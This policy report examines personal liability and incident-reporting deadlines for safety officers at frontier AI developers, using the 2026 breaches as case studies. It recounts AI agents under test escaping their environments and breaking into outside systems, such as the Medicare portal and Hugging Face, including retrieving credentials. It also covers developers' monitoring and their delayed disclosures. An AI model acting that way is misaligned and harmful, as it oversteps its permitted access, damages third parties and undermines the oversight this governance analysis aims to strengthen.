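# Personal liability and reporting deadlines for safety officers at AI companies

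## What personal liability and a reporting deadline each require

Lawmakers could make safety officers at companies that build advanced AI personally liable and set deadlines for reporting to a regulator. A safety officer here means the person a company names as responsible for compliance with safety rules, whatever their job title. Personal liability means that the officer can be penalized as well as the company. A reporting deadline requires the company, or a named person inside it, to tell a regulator within a fixed time that something dangerous has happened or that someone may have broken the rules. Banks and nuclear suppliers have been subject to versions of both rules for decades.

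This report covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) built by several of these companies broke into outside computer systems, and governments sometimes learned of it late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

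### Either rule without the other

California sets a reporting deadline but does not make officers personally liable if a developer fails to report. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, the Act's term for the gravest events, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

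The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would make developers criminally and civilly liable for some hacking by AI agents. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". MeriTalk's account of the bill, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, mentions no reporting deadline.

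American nuclear law imposes both personal liability and a reporting deadline. A director or responsible officer of a company that supplies nuclear plants must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a first notice of a serious safety defect within two days, and an officer who knowingly and consciously keeps silent faces a civil penalty. US federal law has neither rule for AI. In September 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported that a developer who discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it, unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific reporting rule.

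The American and European AI statutes now in force penalize companies. California's penalty falls on the "large frontier developer" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), and the EU's falls on the model's provider (European Commission, *Article 101*). The EU definition of a provider includes a natural person (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 101*), but that person would be fined for developing the model, not for being its safety officer. New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027 also penalize only companies.

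Either rule can fail without the other. An officer who fears prison but has no deadline may delay a report until the internal investigation ends. If a company has a deadline but no officer is personally liable, it can decide that it would rather pay the fine than face the embarrassment of reporting.

### What the officer can lose

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent under test at a frontier developer gets out of its test environment and into another company's server at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. At 9 a.m. on Friday 5 March, an engineer writes to the safety officer that the logs show connections the test should not have allowed. The officer does not pass the message on. Two weeks later the other company complains, engineers go back through the logs, and at 9 a.m. on Monday 22 March they confirm the break-in.

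The mildest form of personal liability is a civil fine, which the officer pays to the state. In the United States, the government usually has to prove only that the violation more likely than not occurred. The weakness of a fine is that the company may pay it for the officer, unless the law forbids this. Lawyers call this indemnification, and it means the money comes from the same place as a corporate fine.

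A professional ban is harder to shift, because no employer or insurer can serve it for the officer. The regulator bars the officer from holding such a post for some years or for life. But it can do this only if it has authority over who may hold the post.

The victim, the company whose server the agent entered, could sue the officer for damages, but it would have to show which part of its loss came from the officer's silence. That is presumably the part that built up between 5 March and 22 March, since the officer knew nothing during the first four days. According to *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026), officers and directors in the US are not normally personally liable for their companies' violations unless they were directly involved in the wrongdoing. The two sides would probably spend a long time litigating whether failing to act on an email counts as direct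 involvement.

The last form is a criminal conviction, with prison, a criminal record or both. Prosecutors have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and no one else can serve a prison sentence for the officer. A single failure to report can lead to more than one of these penalties, because a conviction often ends a career even where no regulator has issued a ban.

### What the officer must have known

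A law also has to specify how blameworthy the officer must be for liability to apply. Under strict liability, the officer's state of mind is irrelevant. If a report was due and nobody sent it, the officer is liable, even if the engineer's message went to a spam folder.

Under negligence, the test is what a competent safety officer would have done with the message. Statutes often phrase this as a duty to take reasonable steps. An officer who forwarded the email within the hour has probably taken them, even if superiors then ignored it. Common practice in the industry is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on systemic risks in frontier AI, uses a case about a vessel without a working radio receiver as a guide to what counts as reasonable. Going without one was common practice, but the court weighed the cost of a receiver against the value of the lost cargo and ruled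 against the owner. Forwarding an email is a smaller burden than buying a receiver, so it would not help the officer much to show that safety officers at rival developers ignore such emails too.

A reckless officer reads the message, sees that it may well describe a break-in, and disregards it. Unlike a negligent officer, the reckless one noticed the risk. An officer acts with knowledge if they are aware that the agent has broken into the server and keep quiet. Knowledge is the hardest level to prove, and a law that punished only knowing silence would give officers a motive to leave awkward messages unopened. American criminal courts address this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

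A single bill can combine different levels of fault. The Hawley–Murphy bill, as MeriTalk describes it, covers operators who "knowingly" run an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. It also covers developers who omit reasonable safeguards when they knew, or "had reason to know", what the agent could do. "Had reason to know" includes people who should have worked it out but did not. That standard is close to negligence and is a low threshold for a crime.

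Supporters of personal liability argue that a company can treat a fine as "just another line item" (Tsetis, 2026, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*). Drawing on his years running a supplement company, Tsetis argues that an executive who is personally liable makes sure that problems surface early and is willing to delay a product.

Critics reply that the officer may lack power over the decision. If a safety officer advises against releasing a model and the chief executive releases it anyway, the penalty falls on the person who objected. Capable people may refuse the job as a result.

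The strength of the critics' objection depends on the level of fault. It is strong against strict liability but weak in the invented case, because the officer needed no authority to forward an email. Tsetis, who invests in Anthropic and xAI, cites his own experience but no data. He does not ask for strict liability. He would punish leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the punishment should be civil or criminal.

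### The parts of a reporting duty

"Report within 72 hours" sounds like a complete rule, but it leaves most of the duty open.

A reporting deadline requires someone with a duty to report. In California that is the developer, so no particular employee breaks the law if no report is filed. Other people may report but don't have to. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official state page from Cal OES, directs members of the public to the same confidential portal as the companies.

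The law must then define the reportable event, and a narrow definition can make the deadline irrelevant. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, in July 2026, Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites the breach and recommends that governments also require reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Reports usually don't have to contain much. California requires them to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

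A reporting deadline also requires a trigger, meaning the event or state of knowledge that starts the period, and a length for that period. Some laws set more than one period. California allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

A short deadline for the first report is tolerable only if that report can be incomplete. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission treats reporting as a staged process in which the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and definitive root causes can wait for the final report. California allows but does not require an amended report when the developer learns more. OpenAI's delay in Australia is an example of what happens without a habit of staged reporting. Fischer and Presta write that the company later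 admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

In California, the penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Supporters of personal liability have figures like this in mind when they argue that companies can treat fines as an expense. That is much harder to do with the EU maximum, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

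A heavier penalty can discourage reporting if it also falls on people who report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and distinguishes two aims: learning from accidents and holding someone responsible for them. It finds that few systems have both aims, because the two often require opposite designs. A voluntary system meant for learning, for instance, does not work if the people who should report expect a fine. An officer who must report an accident and is personally liable for it has the same reason to stay silent. GovAI suggests that regulators pilot safe harbours, rules that protect those who report early and candidly.

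### When the 72 hours begin

The trigger can matter more than the number of hours. In the invented case, a 72-hour limit produces these dates:

| Trigger | Period starts | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| The event itself | Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| First suspicion | Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. | Monday 8 March, 9 a.m. |
| Confirmed knowledge | Monday 22 March, 9 a.m. | Thursday 25 March, 9 a.m. |

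The earliest and latest due dates are three weeks apart. If the period runs from the event, the company misses its deadline a day before anyone there suspects anything, which is harsh but rewards good monitoring. If it runs from confirmed knowledge, the company controls when it starts and can delay it by investigating slowly. Starting from suspicion is a middle option that gives the regulator an early warning but also some false alarms. The drafter still has to decide whose suspicion counts, since the engineer in the example had doubts before writing the email and the officer may claim never to have had any.

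Laws differ on whether suspicion or confirmation starts the deadline, and sometimes drafts of the same law differ too. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act referred to a "reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred", a phrase that Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reproduces. When the governor signed the Act, her press release described 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred", according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which sounds like confirmed knowledge. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar rule for public companies. They have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, but only if they determine that it is material to investors. California's Act uses the word "discovering" without defining it, so it could mean either suspicion or confirmation. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial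 Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define the word themselves, so for now each developer has a say in when its deadline starts.

### Incident reports and violation reports

An incident report to a regulator covers a harmful or dangerous event. A violation report covers a possible breach of the law or of the company's own binding safety rules, whether or not any harm followed. The break-in of 1 March calls for an incident report. If the developer had instead promised in its published safety framework to test every agent on an isolated network, then skipped the isolation, and the agent had behaved perfectly, there would be a violation but no incident. Incidents also happen without violations, such as when a company follows every rule and an agent escapes anyway.

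The AI statutes require incident reports by a deadline, but they mostly treat reporting violations as a right of employees. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB0315* forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act and tells the authorities or a superior. Such a disclosure is voluntary and has no deadline. The bill also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports it receives with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer the employee accuses. An officer who had received those reports would find it difficult to plead ignorance later.

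A deadline for reporting violations would be harder to draft than one for reporting incidents. An engineer can see from a log that an agent reached an outside server, but whether the company broke its own framework is a legal judgment, and its lawyers may disagree about it for months. If the reporting period started only when they agreed, it might never start. Suspicion of a violation is a more workable trigger, but officers who fear a personal penalty will then report every doubt they have.

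## Who answers for safety inside AI companies today

Anthropic comes closest to having a single safety officer. Its main rivals divide the job between committees and executives.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to appoint such an officer. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May, but kept the post.

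Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its safety officer as "a designated member of staff" who approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and ensures the policy has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear and receives reports of possible violations.

The governance section describes the post but doesn't name its holder. The trade site AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan probably still held it when version 3.0 came out, because *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, seems to count the chief science officer among those with a veto.

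Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead, which on paper gives the officer a veto. But the governance section has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and it does not specify whom the officer reports to or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can, an officer who uses the veto risks being dismissed. A co-founder is better placed to take that risk than a hired compliance manager would be.

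Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and, according to Anthropic, can over time appoint a majority of the board. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other developers' models pose the same danger anyway. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

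Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, and it updates the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and "may provide public notice", but it does not promise to tell a regulator. About once a year, an outside firm reviews compliance with the policy's main procedures only.

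The officer's post belongs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that California does not enforce. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains to laboratory staff that a developer's commitments in its SB 53 framework are legally binding. A large developer that breaks them can be fined, but a breach of the voluntary policy alone does not lead to that fine. Anthropic has proposed that the law should require developers' frameworks to identify the corporate officer primarily accountable for them.

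### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards. The company's executives ("OpenAI Leadership") can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The group can recommend anything from approving a release to requiring more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but it cannot stop a release by itself. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board committee had authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

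OpenAI has also had a head of preparedness, who leads the testing of models for severe risks. The framework's summary of who decides does not mention this post, so its holder seems to have influence but no veto. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

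Two people spoke for OpenAI's safety work when the company briefed reporters on its Astra model in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes Amelia Glaese as a vice president overseeing safety work and Saachi Jain as someone who "oversees safety at OpenAI", so it is unclear from these descriptions which of them a regulator should contact.

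OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. In November, the company described a process in which a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. The resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), which suggests that some are not. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so somebody there can stop a release, but the company's account does not identify who made that decision.

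OpenAI has a separate document for outside reporting, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law. Under it, staff triage, investigate and escalate a possible incident, then analyse whether the law requires a report. If it does, the company gathers information from the investigation and reports within the deadline. That order suits a law whose reporting period starts with confirmed knowledge, but it is riskier if the period starts at first suspicion, since the investigation could use up most of the time. The procedure also covers only incidents, so it would not catch a skipped safety test that harmed nobody.

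### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers published less about individual responsibility in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind assigned approval of its plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Meta assigned the final review of a model's risk to "senior-level decision-makers". xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each main area of risk, which would come closer to personal responsibility, but it did not explicitly give these people the power to block a release. SB 53 has required all three to publish frameworks since January 2026, and the newer documents may divide the work differently.

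| Developer | Person in charge | Can they stop a release? | Who can overrule them? | Must the company tell outsiders that it broke its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently, by refusing approval | Not specified | No, public notice is optional |
| OpenAI | None; an advisory group recommends | No, executives decide | Executives; a board committee can delay a release | No, unless the breach is also a reportable incident |
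| Google DeepMind (2025) | None; councils approve plans | The councils may, by refusing approval | Not specified | No, but it aims to share some serious risks with governments |
| Meta (2025) | None; senior decision-makers | Yes, as a group | Not specified | No |
| xAI (2025) | Planned "risk owners" | Not specified | Not specified | No, but it promised to alert law enforcement to imminent threats |

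The answers in the last column reflect both the law and company policy. SB 53 requires companies to report incidents but not their own violations. The EU's Code of Practice calls for independent and properly resourced risk staff. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

An officer who breaks internal rules may be fired, but making the officer pay damages requires a lawsuit. In the United States, the duties of directors and officers depend on the state where the company is incorporated. Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, although Meta reportedly considered reincorporating in Texas in 2025. xAI is incorporated in Nevada.

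Delaware's duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for bringing legal problems to their attention. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" would make them liable, and he thought this was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

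In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule that directors are liable if they set up no reporting system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have. Shareholders had sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. The shareholders lost because the bank had a compliance system and nothing suggested that the directors had knowingly ignored its failures.

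*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders a better chance in suits against directors. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass warnings on. The company pointed to its safety manuals and government inspections, but the court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. A court could well take the same view of a frontier AI developer whose directors never discuss whether its agents can escape.

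Those cases were about directors, but in January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty to officers in a suit against McDonald's former global head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area, and must either deal with warning signs or report them upward. If a warning is alarming enough, an officer may have to speak up even outside that area. Laster let the claim proceed past an early motion but did not find that the officer had done anything wrong. Five weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem.

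In the invented case, the engineer's email of 5 March is this kind of warning. If the safety officer is a corporate officer in the legal sense, they would have had to act on it or send it to the chief executive or the board. A chief science officer very likely is a corporate officer, but a more junior "designated member of staff" might not be.

### Why bad faith is hard to prove

An officer acts in bad faith only if they know they are neglecting their duty. The plaintiff would have to show that the safety officer understood what the email might mean and deliberately did nothing. An officer who skimmed it, misjudged it or assumed the engineer would follow up was careless but did not act in bad faith. In *Segway v. Cai* (2023), the scooter maker sued its former president over accounting problems she had allegedly ignored. The court dismissed the claim and held that the standard is as high for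 officers as for directors.

Shareholders can also sue an officer for gross negligence on the company's behalf, and Delaware law does not let the company's charter waive that claim. But gross negligence is close to recklessness, so missing one email would probably not qualify.

Shareholders will find it hard to get proof of what the officer knew before their suit survives a motion to dismiss, so they start by asking to inspect company records. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, which would not normally include the engineer's email. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board could help the directors by making it hard to argue that they had no reporting system, but could also help shareholders by recording what the directors knew.

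SB 53 may make bad faith somewhat easier to show. Delaware courts treat knowingly causing a company to break the law as bad faith, even if the officer believed it would be profitable. A developer's framework is binding under SB 53 rather than a voluntary promise, so an officer who knowingly lets the company ignore it is letting the company break the law.

### Who can sue, and for what

The claim belongs to the company, so either the board can sue the officer or a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf. The shareholder must normally ask the board to act first, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. This is a serious obstacle when the safety officer is the only person accused, because the directors may be able to consider the request impartially and refuse it.

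Neither the owner of the server that the agent entered nor the public could enforce this duty. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people the business affects. But Delaware lets only shareholders enforce that requirement, and they normally need to own at least 2% of the shares, though a smaller stake can be enough at a listed company.

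Any damages go to the company, which must have suffered a loss, so there would be nothing to recover if the break-in of 1 March cost the developer nothing. Insurance can also cover much of the bill. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Directors and officers still have reason to take these suits seriously. Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors and officers settled one about user privacy on the second day of trial in July 2025, about seven years after shareholders first sued.

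The duty of oversight requires officers to report problems to the board, but not to a regulator. Because the duty protects the company and its shareholders, an officer who tells the board everything has fulfilled it. The directors can then lawfully keep the matter to themselves unless another law requires them to report it. If they deliberately ignore that law's deadline, shareholders may have a claim, but the suit comes after the harm, and the regulator still hasn't been warned.

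xAI's officers have even less to fear. Nevada makes them liable for damages only if a breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let many companies reserve suits of this kind for shareholders who own up to 3% of the stock. At SpaceX a stake of that size would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

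## How long it took to report the AI agent breaches of 2026

A breach may go unreported because the developer does not know what its agent has done, or because the developer knows and has not told anyone. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of the breach can shorten only the second kind of delay.

The table gives the main dates for four of the 2026 breaches. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time. "Open" marks a date that is unconfirmed.

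| Case | Breach | Developer knew | Victim learned | A government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, from OpenAI | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July; date of OpenAI's own notice open | Date open; OpenAI told the EU's AI Office | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
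| Google's Gemini, three companies | May, day open | Open | Open | Open | Date open, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April, day open | Open, but by 30 July | Open | Open | 30 July, from Anthropic |

There have been many more incidents than these. OpenAI alone has notified over 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

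### The Medicare breach

The Medicare case is the best documented of the four because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them in a timeline.

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model it did not intend to release. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Between 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal belonging to the agency Services Australia. It was still 18 June in San Francisco, which is probably why some reports give that date. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent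 accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. It started to review earlier training and evaluation runs only after the Hugging Face attack in July, and its security team had documented the breach by Wednesday 12 August. The team did not tell anyone in Australia for another 29 days. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, Australian time.

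Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. Its staff began testing the claim after the weekend. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a security weakness, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. By then at least 34 days had passed since OpenAI documented the breach, and anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the gap between someone detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

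The government was also slow to share the news internally. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. That day an aide to the responsible minister asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, answered that it had not, because his team had focused on verifying and containing the problem. The day before, he had texted the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

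The public found out on 24 September, 97 days after the breach and 14 days after the email, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. The government was mostly responsible for those last 14 days. A statutory deadline would not have shortened them unless the law also named an office to read reports promptly and pass them on.

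### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Eight days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee on AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jo Briskey, the committee's chair, called the breach "utterly unacceptable".

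Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. The company's Frontier Governance Framework puts these steps in much the same order. Kwon said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information.

The extra month does not seem to have made the notice accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In a public statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved from Services Australia. Unless OpenAI meant different things by the word, the first notice was wrong on a point that matters to anyone trying to secure a server. Officials repeated the error in a briefing for the minister on 18 September. A notice in August, even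 with the same mistake, would have let the agency close the portal a month earlier.

Committee members also asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers. Kwon replied that staff had seen a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. His answer explains the choice of inbox but not the month's delay. On 1 September, nine days before the email, Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the breach did not come up, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

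It is also unclear who at OpenAI decided when to send the notification email. Antena 3 attributes the email to the legal and security teams, which used AI to write parts of it, while Information Age attributes it to the security team. Neither account identifies who chose the date. If Australian law had made individuals liable for late notice, investigators would have had to establish who made the decision, and several people could have blamed each other. A law that requires the company to name a responsible officer in advance avoids that problem.

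Nobody at OpenAI appears to have faced personal consequences. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics predicts no consequences for the company either.

Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed. This complicates the case for harsh penalties for late notice, because an officer who expected a ban or a prison sentence for being a month late could have chosen to stay silent, and probably would not have been caught.

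OpenAI has reported faster since then. By the time of the hearing, it was monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. Kwon said this monitoring had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, the week before he testified. This is a single case, and it happened while the Australian press was watching, but it suggests that a short deadline is feasible once the monitoring is in place.

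In September OpenAI also set itself deadlines for publishing incidents, according to news reports quoted by a ministerial aide. It has six business days to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. OpenAI presumably decides when an incident is ready, and therefore when the six days start.

### Hugging Face, Gemini and Anthropic's models

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before the developer did. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A reporting deadline that started when OpenAI knew would have begun four days after the attack became public. A report would still have been useful, because it could have told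 Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it. GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which would shorten this kind of delay.

California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the attack there. The company did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta do not say when OpenAI notified the office. OpenAI, the testing organisation METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the attack on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This was 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, though the company may have said something publicly before then.

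In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside firm, Irregular. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. They do not specify whether the two months run from the breach or from Google's discovery of it, and it is unclear when the three companies or any government found out.

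If the reporting period starts when a developer learns of a breach, and a testing firm notices the breach first, the period may not start until the firm tells the developer. A firm that depends on developers for work has little reason to do so quickly. A legislature could treat the tester's knowledge as the developer's, or require the tester to report too.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the first breach was in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. It is unclear when Anthropic found out, or when it told the three organisations and any government.

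Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. If the review that found the three breaches also began after that attack, Anthropic published them within about two weeks of finding them, and nearly all the delay was in detecting them.

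For neither Google nor Anthropic is it clear who decided when to disclose, or whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had a say.

### Delay in detecting and delay in telling

| Case | Breach to developer's knowledge | Developer's knowledge to first notice | Breach to public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Hugging Face | 7 days after the attack ended | Open | 3 days after the attack ended |
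| Gemini | Open | Open | Nearly two months or more |
| Anthropic | Open, at most 120 days | Open | 91 to 120 days |

Only the Medicare case has figures for both kinds of delay. The email came 83 days after the breach, and 54 of those days had passed before OpenAI documented what its agent had done. Even a rule requiring notice within an hour would not have shortened those 54 days, because OpenAI's safety officer, if it had one, could not have reported a breach that nobody at the company had noticed.

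Developers need monitoring and good records to shorten the first delay. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Medicare activity and called in staff for urgent review. Without such systems, a developer has to search old logs, which is slow and expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. The search goes back to November 2025. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve. A law could also require the officer to take reasonable steps to monitor agents, so that failing to monitor them would itself be a fault.

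During the 29 days, by contrast, OpenAI had documented the breach and had an address to write to. A reporting deadline that ran from knowledge of the breach would have covered exactly this period. So would personal liability for an officer who knew of the breach and did not report it, whether the law required negligence or a higher level of fault.

### Australia's response

In June 2026 no Australian rule clearly required OpenAI to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law that changed this, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon said a mandatory scheme would give companies "clear expectations".

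The government ordered a rapid review in September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published its 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the findings, according to the tracker blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the published wording is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This covers misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting in ways its users did not intend) as well as cyber incidents, so it could apply to events that touched no outside system.

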